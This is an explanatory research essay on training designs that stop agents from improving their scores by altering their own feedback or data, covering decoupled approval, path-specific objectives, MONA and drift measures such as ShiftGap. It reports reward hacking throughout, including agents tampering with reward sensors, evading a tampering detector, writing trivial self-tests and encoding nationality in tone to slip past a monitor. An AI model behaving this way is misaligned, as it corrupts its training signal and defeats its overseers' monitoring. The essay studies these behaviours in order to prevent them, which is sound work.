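A broken tool call both ended Composer's attempt and kept the failure out of training. When an agent's choices affect the feedback it learns from, training can reinforce choices that improve the feedback without improving the work. Several training designs try to ensure that an action can't raise its own score by changing the data or the grader.

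*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads the maximum. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives, and calls a state corrupt if the two differ there. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot never gets evidence against the sensor's reading in the shower.

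### Why observed rewards can't expose a faulty sensor

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can solve this problem without some limit on how rewards can go wrong. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. For any world, there is a second world where each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but the sensor's errors make the agent observe the same numbers. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true total of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other.

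Suppose also that the best policy in each world earns 100 and the worst earns 0. The agent falls short of the best by 10 in one world and by 90 in the other. An agent that earns 50 in both falls short by 50 in both, and no policy can keep both shortfalls below 50. This shortfall is called regret. The theorem states that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The robot gains nothing by avoiding the shower and baking cakes instead, because the reward for cakes might be the faulty one.

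A more careful agent could treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, but this doesn't help enough, even in easier problems where few states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues constructed such problems in which this agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but the same observations also fit a world in which that state is the worst.

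### Feedback about states the agent is not in

The solution is to let the agent learn about a state from outside that state. It could watch an expert choose between options, read stories about what people value, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of a situation other than the one it is in. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning.

Suppose the robot moves between three rooms, and in each room it receives reports about all three. At most one room corrupts the reports the robot receives there.

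| Robot is in | Reported reward, workshop | Reported reward, kitchen | Reported reward, shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner sees only the report on the room it is in, which is 0 for the workshop, 1 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. At most one room is corrupt, so any one of those values could be wrong, or none. With all nine reports, the robot can compare the reports from different rooms. Those from the workshop and the kitchen agree, and at least one of these rooms is not corrupt, so both sets of reports must be true. The shower's reports differ from them on two rooms, so the shower is corrupt.

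If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote whenever it can get reports of that reward from more than 2q states. A single report is enough if it comes from a state the designers know to be safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret then falls to zero.

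The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is learning about. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are wonderful gives the same wrong report in every room, so the majority vote is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgment probably need a different analysis.

Decoupled feedback gives the agent evidence about a situation that doesn't all come from being in that situation. The agent can still choose which situations it meets, so the mix of cases in its data can drift. The method also needs several independent reports on each situation and a limit on how many can be wrong. The proofs cover problems with a finite list of states that the agent can revisit, but a language model agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Nobody seems to have tested the full scheme on such agents.

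### Judging an action the agent did not carry out

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a practical algorithm. The agent still receives feedback in its current state, but the feedback concerns an action that it drew separately. One step of training runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
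2. It independently draws another action k, the query, from the same policy in the same state.
3. A supervisor scores the query. The score δ(s, k), called approval, reflects how good an idea k would be, including its later consequences.
4. The score reaches the agent through a channel that action a may have tampered with. The agent therefore receives d = δ(s, k) + c, where c is the distortion that a caused.
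5. The trainer updates the policy's parameters θ as if the agent had taken the query: θ ← θ + α d ∇log π(k|s), where α is the step size.

Training is myopic, since approval already takes later consequences into account.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-action problem. The supervisor gives 1 to working and 0 to tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives. If the agent takes each action half the time, it receives the following scores.

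| Action carried out | Score if the query is to work | Score if the query is to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

If the supervisor scored the action that the agent carried out, working would earn 1 and tampering 10, so training would favour tampering. With independent queries, working scores 1 higher than tampering, which is the true difference. The gap stays at 1 however often the agent tampers, because the distortion raises the average score of both queries equally.

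The distortion contributes E[c ∇log π(k|s)] to the average update. Because the agent draws a and k independently, this equals E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]. The second factor is zero, so the distortion adds noise but doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't.

### How well decoupled approval worked

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The agent receives feedback as a number encoded by the distance between two blocks on the floor, and it can push or carry the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the number received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

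| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Comparison: reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

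The comparison learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient learner matched it. Most of the fall from 78% came from myopic training on approval. The learner that received approval for its own actions never went looking for the blocks, but it tampered when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed this opportunistic tampering. The differences between the policy-gradient learners' returns are within the variation between runs, so decoupling did not clearly lower returns here.

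The value of decoupling depends on the task. In another game, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, approval-based learners tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and large distortions, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in every problem, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

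The researchers also tried to penalize tampering directly. They trained a detector on recorded examples, and it caught every previously unseen tampering episode from a standard learner. A new agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

Drawing the action and the query independently at each step is not enough to separate feedback from actions in Q-learning. Over a long run, the agent has periods when it often tampers and also often draws tampering as the query. Queries about tampering therefore coincide with inflated scores, although neither causes the other. A similar link between a learner's policy and its conditions kept Q-learning cooperating in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In the two-action problem, decoupled Q-learning without a correction favoured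 working on more than 80% of steps in 15 of 100 runs. When the researchers weighted each update by the inverse of the query's probability, 98 of 100 did.

The argument also assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only the scores of queries about those same actions. For example, a chatbot that persuades a user to enjoy flattery raises the user's rating of flattering replies but not of blunt ones. If tampering in the example added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would score 10p on average, where p is the probability that the agent tampers, and queries about working would still score 1. Training would favour working only while p is below 10%. An agent that rarely tampers at the start could still learn to work, which fits the researchers'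 suggestion that weaker assumptions might be enough.

Decoupled approval stops an action from improving its own grade by distorting the feedback. However, the actions the agent carries out still determine which situations come next, and therefore which queries it draws. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term merit of an action that nobody carried out. In the main experiments, the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from reliable rewards. It gave feedback over about 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge. Published tests seem to cover only simulated games and small abstract problems, not language model agents.

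### Leaving some causal routes out of the score

A designer may accept some of an agent's effects on its data but not others. For example, a news service may want to earn its readers' loyalty without changing their opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a score that separates the acceptable effects from the others. The paper calls parts of the environment, such as people's political beliefs, delicate if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

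Their method starts from a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. A recommended article affects whether the reader clicks now. It also affects the reader's tastes, which affect later clicks. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if some chain of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its reward. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. The designer computes it in three steps:

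1. Name the delicate variable Z, here the readers' tastes.
2. Estimate how Z would have developed if the agent had taken some default action.
3. Score the agent's actual action as if Z had followed that course, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

The estimate in step 2 is called the natural distribution of Z. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to obtain it. The most principled is to simulate what a trusted policy would have done. A simpler way is to use a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, and the simplest is to hold Z at its current value. In all three, the estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns.

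In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path. The long path gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path gives 10 if the person is out of the way, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific objective holds the person's position at its current value, so the short path gives no reward even after a push. An agent with this objective gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

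The agent still reacts to changes it did not aim for. For example, if a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues also repeated Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' tastes as delicate but allowing the recommenders to influence their loyalty. They applied the objective to the outer loop, so that each recommender's rank depended on how it would have scored if tastes had followed their natural course. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

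Users' tastes still drifted under every method because the simulation's own rules produce drift. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift by repeating the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires a delicate variable to withstand unintended influence. They note that earlier methods, including decoupled approval, also assume stability without stating it, and that it seems hard to prove.

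Decoupled approval is a special case of this framework in which the delicate variable is the feedback mechanism and the default action is another sample from the agent's own policy.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to work through the variables that the designer excludes, but not the incentive to use others. In the simulation, the recommenders could still gain by changing which readers visited. The method also requires a causal model. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't show how the delicate variable Z would have developed under the default action while everything else responded to the actual one, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer must also be able to measure Z, which is hard if it is a person's beliefs. The largest learner in the published tests was a network with 100 hidden units. Applying the method to a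 language model that talks to real people would need a credible model of how those people change.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A designer without a causal model can cut off all later effects at once by training the agent myopically. The agent then has no reason to plan, so someone else has to supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title abbreviates "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposed doing this with a second reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

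r(s, a) + expected later rewards

and MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's forecast:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer judges the action that the agent takes. The agent gets credit for a plan only if the overseer can see why the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

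In one of their experiments, an agent did something very close to making its own data easier. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The agent then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also reinforced the tests that had made that reward easy to earn. After about 500 training steps, the agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input. A data gate that checked only whether the tests were correct would have admitted these tests.

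MONA gave the agent the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning but didn't pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. The agent's score was lower, but its code did better on separate tests it hadn't written. The experiment prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. It is therefore hard to predict how large the improvement would be in normal training.

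In another experiment, the same model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summary alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same income more doubtfully, but agents trained with MONA did not.

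### What MONA costs

In the loan task, a right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents reached about that level, and ordinary agents exceeded it. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so they lost nothing they valued. The loss would matter when the agent finds a good strategy that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite, as an example, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game.

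In theory, how well the agent performs depends on the quality of the approval. If approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals what an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In a small grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then score twice. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to plan several steps ahead to do well, but those that planned too far ahead went back to blocking the camera.

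*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the published results for this game and then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. In the published runs, the ordinary learner blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA learner never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The learned approval came from two small classifiers, which predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the cheat. The best agent trained on it never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

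That drop probably overstates how much the method hurts performance. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations once. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, since an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. A long run with learned approval would show whether performance recovers, cheating returns, or both.

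Approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries in a way that swayed the frozen copy. Basing approval on results removes the need for a human forecast, but it again lets the agent gain reward by influencing later steps, which MONA was meant to prevent.

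MONA removes the incentive to set up easier conditions for later steps, but the agent can still gain by fooling the overseer at the current step or by using any cheat that fits into a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. The method needs an overseer who can forecast how useful a step will be, and steps small enough to judge. It is the only design discussed here with published tests on language models, but those tasks had just two steps, and today's agents may take hundreds. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most problems and the risks were limited.

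### Broken calls, easy tests and changing users

The designs differ in whether they would remove the incentive for the kinds of behaviour described in earlier sections, as the table shows. Except for those based on the experiments already described, the entries are inferences from how the designs work.

| Design | Breaking a call to escape a penalty | Writing easy tests for oneself | Making users easier to please later |
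|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Yes, if the supervisor also scores broken calls | Yes | Yes, unless users come to favour the agent's own habits |
| Path-specific objective | Yes, if the designer excludes the effect on which attempts count | Yes, if the designer excludes the tests | Yes, if the designer excludes users' tastes |
| MONA | No | Yes | Yes, but pleasing them now still pays |

MONA would not have stopped Composer's broken calls, because the push towards getting dropped is part of the current update. Under decoupled approval, the trainer would discard feedback based on the action the agent carried out. That action is independent of the query, so discarding would affect all queries equally and the push would disappear. But it would return if the trainer also discarded queries that were themselves broken calls.

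A path-specific objective would score each call as though the attempt had counted toward training, which in practice amounts to Cursor's fix. When the problem is a faulty rule about which attempts enter training, correcting the rule takes less work than implementing any of these designs.

Decoupled approval and MONA change only the agent's updates, so an outer loop can still reveal an incentive that those updates hide. For example, a developer who trained with MONA but chose among checkpoints by their total reward on tests the agent had written would again be favoring checkpoints that write easy tests. The news simulation avoided this problem by using the path-specific objective in the outer loop's ranking.

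## How can a trainer tell a better agent from easier data?

None of these designs prevents every way an agent can shift its data, so a trainer also has to measure where a gain came from. The training reward can't show this, since the rise from 0.55 to 0.83 in the first section could come from a better agent, easier data or both.

### Scoring both agents on the same cases

The most direct method is to set aside a sample of the original cases before training starts, keep it out of the training data, and have every version of the agent attempt it. Every version then faces the same cases, so any difference in score beyond noise is a difference in skill. The trainer must be able to pose the cases again, which is possible with mathematics questions but not with a user whose tastes the agent has already changed.

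A trainer who can't afford separate tests can reweight the training data instead:

1. Sort the cases into kinds, for example by how often the starting agent solved them.
2. Compute the current agent's average score on each kind from its training attempts.
3. Average those scores, using each kind's original share as its weight.

For the agent whose data drifted to 90% easy cases, reweighting to an equal mix of easy and hard cases gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which shows that the easier data inflated the reported score of 0.83. The easy and hard labels have to stay fixed, because if the trainer relabels questions by the current agent's solve rate, a hard question that the agent has mastered becomes an easy one, and real improvement looks like drift.

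Reweighting gets less reliable as a kind of case becomes rare in the new data, because a few attempts then represent a large part of the original mix. The table shows the effect for 1,000 attempts by the same agent.

| Hard cases among 1,000 attempts | Weight of each hard attempt | Standard error of the reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.063 |
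| 0 | undefined | none; any average from 0.45 to 0.95 fits the data |

If the data no longer contains any hard cases, the agent's score on them could be anything from 0 to 1. Statistical correction can't narrow that range, so the trainer needs new attempts at those cases. A trainer can guard against this by drawing a tenth of all attempts from the original mix throughout the run. If half of that mix is hard, this provides at least about 50 hard attempts in every 1,000.

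Reweighting also fails if the remaining attempts within a kind are unrepresentative. Suppose the agent solves half of the hard questions 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If only the second half disappears, the reweighted average rises from 0.55 to 0.625 even though the agent hasn't changed. Dropping time-outs has a similar effect, because the success rate among finished attempts is higher than the true rate. The trainer should therefore count every attempt the agent started, including those never used in an update.

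### The ShiftGap

*DRED* introduced a measure for agents that train on an adaptively chosen mix of game levels. With V(i) for the agent's average return on level i, P(i) for how often the sampler now picks that level, and L for the original set of training levels,

ShiftGap = Σ P(i) V(i) − (1/|L|) Σ V(i)

The first sum runs over every level the sampler can pick, including any added by a generator, and the second runs over the original levels. The ShiftGap is the agent's score on its own mix minus its score on the original one. This is the mix term from the first section, with equal original shares for all levels. Computing it requires no held-out levels, but returns must be comparable across levels, or a level with a high maximum score will count as easy.

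A positive ShiftGap doesn't prove that training did harm. The agent that drifted to 90% easy cases has a ShiftGap of 0.28, although it lost no skill. To measure how much harm the adaptive mix did, a trainer has to compare the agent with one trained on the original mix.

*DRED* made that comparison on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. It trained agents on 200 levels per game, using a sampler that favoured levels where the agent's prediction of its own return was furthest off. On average, scores on unseen levels were 30% higher than with even sampling. In FruitBot, Miner and StarPilot, however, the sampler did not improve scores on unseen levels and lowered scores on the training levels.

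In Miner, the adaptively trained agent scored 11.3 over the full training set, against 12.6 for the evenly trained one. On its own mix of levels it did about as well as the evenly trained agent, so its training curve did not show the problem. The ShiftGap matched the shortfall to within measurement error. The standard check for overfitting, the difference between scores on training levels and unseen levels, was misleading here. It shrank as the researchers added training levels, but only because the training scores fell.

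The remedy is to tie the adaptive mix to the original one. The researchers tested this in Minigrid, a simple navigation world, because Procgen doesn't let them control how levels are built. They started from 512 levels in which patches of moss tended to lie near the goal and lava far from it. Their method, also called DRED, trains a generator to imitate those levels. The agent first practises only on the originals, and the sampler then draws more and more from a pool that also contains generated levels. The table compares DRED with methods that tie the mix to the original more loosely or not at all.

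| Levels used in training | Score on the 512 original levels | Score on held-out levels | ShiftGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, picked evenly | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Originals, picked adaptively | 0.92 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Levels evolved by random edits, no originals | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Originals plus random edits, mixed from the start | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Originals plus random edits, phased in | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
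| Originals plus imitations, phased in (DRED) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The agent trained only on evolved levels scored 0.27 on the originals and, judging by its ShiftGap, about 0.93 on its own levels, so it had learned a different task very well. The two rows that combine originals with random edits differ only in whether training introduced the edited levels gradually. Doing so raised the held-out score from 0.49 to 0.77. The gradual start therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and the better generator adds a little more.

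The fixed-mix comparison needs a test set of held-out cases, because an agent can otherwise score well by memorising answers. The evenly trained agent in the top row has a ShiftGap of zero by definition, yet its score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on levels it had not practised. A ShiftGap near zero also doesn't prove that the mix stayed the same. The adaptive sampler in the second row had moved far from the original mix, but the agent did about equally well everywhere, so its average score hardly changed.

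*DRED* learns the original distribution from examples. An earlier method, SAMPLR, from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), assumes that the designer knows that distribution. The sampler can favour the levels the agent learns most from, while the agent trains on simulated rewards and outcomes that occur as often as they would in the real environment. Developers usually know the true distribution of a simulator they built, but not the distribution of their customers' requests.

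### When a new agent attracts different tasks

All these comparisons assume that the original mix is the right standard. In deployment, a new agent may bring about a new mix. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analysed this for agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They distinguish two kinds of improvement:

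- Improvement on the current agent's tasks is the average difference between the new and old agents' scores on the tasks that users now bring.
- Improvement on each agent's own tasks is the new agent's average on the tasks that users would bring to it, minus the old agent's average on the tasks they bring now.

An agent's score and its ability can change in opposite directions. In the table, candidate A is better than the current agent at everything, so users trust it with harder requests. Candidate B is worse at everything, so users stop bringing it hard requests.

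| Agent | Score, easy | Score, hard | Share of hard requests it attracts | Average on current requests | Average on its own requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.675 | 0.51 |
| Candidate B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

On current requests, A gains 0.125 and B loses 0.05. On their own requests, A loses 0.04 and B gains 0.23. A company that adopted whichever version had the higher success rate after release would reject A and keep B, even though A is the better agent.

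Cai and colleagues proved that the two measures of improvement differ by at most the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions. With two kinds of task, this distance is the change in the share of either one, which is 0.3 for candidate A. Their proof also gives a tighter limit, the distance multiplied by the spread of the new agent's scores across tasks. For A this is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, which equals the difference between 0.125 and −0.04.

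To guarantee improvement after users respond, the trainer must know a limit on the response before releasing the agent, and the gain on current tasks must exceed that limit. The trainer can't measure the response beforehand, because the requests a new agent attracts can be sampled only after its release. Even then, measuring the change takes many records. By the paper's formula, 1,000 logged tasks from each period, sorted into ten kinds, give the distance between the periods only to within 0.19 at 95% confidence, and 10,000 tasks to within 0.06. Like reweighting, the formula assumes that each agent scores about the same on all tasks of one kind. The paper's experiment used fixed sets of programming problems, so it did not test the paper's account of users' responses.

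An A/B test is a rough substitute. Its earliest results approximate the comparison on current tasks, and later results also reflect how users have responded. If a version's lead grows or shrinks over the weeks, a trainer should check whether the requests that version receives have changed.

### How much improvement a frozen model shows

A fixed mix removes drift but not noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can appear to improve when it has not. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, for three rounds of 256 problems each. In some runs it learned from its own solutions, which the trainer kept if they had the right final answer (STaR) or agreed with the model's most common answer. Other runs trained it on solutions from a much stronger model, as a comparison that should show new ability. The researchers also ran the same tests on an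 untrained copy, with 128 attempts at every problem, so that any change in its results would be an artefact.

An untrained model can appear to improve when it is compared with itself. One common statistic counts the problems that the starting model never solved in 128 attempts and the later model solved at least once. When an untrained copy was tested as the later model on 60 AIME problems, it "newly solved" 7 of the 25 it had missed the first time, a rate of 0.28, because the lucky answers fell on different problems in each test. Requiring two right answers instead of one removed all seven, but the average rate was still 0.058 across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, so the single comparison had understated the remaining noise.

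Xu and colleagues therefore pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each problem separately against it. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn, the test detected no improvement in any of the 11.

The limited direct evidence suggests that self-training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, rather than giving it new abilities. On the two test sets where the count is informative, self-training raised the success rate on nine problems from below half to roughly 59% or more. The starting model had already solved all nine at least once in 128 attempts. With so few problems, the true share of newly solved problems that the starting model could already solve could be as low as 70%, and four of the nine came from a run that practised on the test questions themselves.

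The pooled test supports the same reading. Training on the stronger model's solutions raised the success rate on 8 to 11 problems per run, out of the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training raised it on at most two. For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. Three short rounds of self-training seem to have made the model more reliable at problems within its reach. This is real skill, but a longer run or another model might behave differently.

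A rising average on a fixed set can also hide losses. On a set of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, STaR raised accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%. The model gained 149 problems and lost 106 that it had solved before. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically gained 10 and lost 8.

Noise can also hide real gains. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a strict rule with 48 test tasks accepted 2 of 288 proposed changes to an agent. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that 26% to 39% of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though the uncertainty was large. A trainer who demands strong evidence from a small test will discard many improvements.

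### What to log during a run

A trainer can check directly for drift by recording the share of each difficulty level in the training data, the share of attempts it drops for each reason and difficulty level, and the variety of the tasks. The first record would show tail narrowing, and the second would have shown Composer's broken calls. Nobody seems to have tested how early either one would warn of a decline.

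The length of attempts is a better-supported warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose turns per attempt jumped, and whose reward fell about 15 training steps later. The guide treats anything above one and a half times the normal number of turns as a warning. That threshold comes from a few runs of one agent, so there is little evidence about how often it would give false alarms.

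*Phantom Gains* also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreeing with the most common answer, and all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. The table gives accuracy on the 60 AIME problems, with the share of answers that hit the length limit in brackets.

| Run | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% (4%) | 20.8% (18%) | 6.4% (24%) | 19.2% (76%) |
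| 2 | 17.6% (4%) | 0% (100%) | stopped | |
| 3 | 18.3% (5%) | 29.5% (47%) | 9.0% (96%) | stopped |

In runs 1 and 3, cut-off answers multiplied in the first round, while accuracy was still rising, and accuracy fell one round later. There was no such early sign in run 2, where everything failed at once. A rise in cut-off answers can also be a false alarm. In a similar run on easier problems, their share rose from 16% to 24% and then fell to 8%, and the model improved.

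A trainer who watched only the training signal in run 3 would have seen steady progress as the model broke down in the second round. The share of the model's most common answers that were correct rose from 78% to 85%, and its attempts agreed with one another more.

Answer length can also distort the final comparison. Models trained on the stronger model's solutions copied its wordy style, and on the set of 1,163 problems the share of cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. When those answers were scored as they stood, the most effective training method appeared to do the most harm. Logging cut-off answers took almost no effort and exposed the error.

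Simple measures of variety have done poorly at predicting when accuracy will fall. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a proposer and solver for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. Two measures of how varied the generated text was did not predict the decline, and neither did the variance of the rewards or the randomness of the model's choices.

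After each round, Wang and colleagues fitted a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then measured how much harder the next round's text was for the model to predict than the text it had learned from, and called this difference the learnable information gain. The gain reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak and six before the decline, and they report the same pattern for five other methods. They stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

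Zero gain shows that a round brought little new material, but not whether the mix became easier. Suppose a round's data were half easy and half hard, and the small model predicted both kinds equally well. If the next round were 90% easy, with the same sort of text, the measured gain would be exactly zero, the same as if nothing had changed. Counting cases by difficulty would distinguish the two.

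Other work also suggests that a trainer should look beyond test scores. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that signals computed during training changed before standard validation scores did, in both language generation and image classification. The leaky-gate experiments by Pu and colleagues are weaker evidence of early warning because they compared runs with different leaks. They show that the gap between reward and true accuracy is more sensitive than the test score, but not that it changes earlier within a run.
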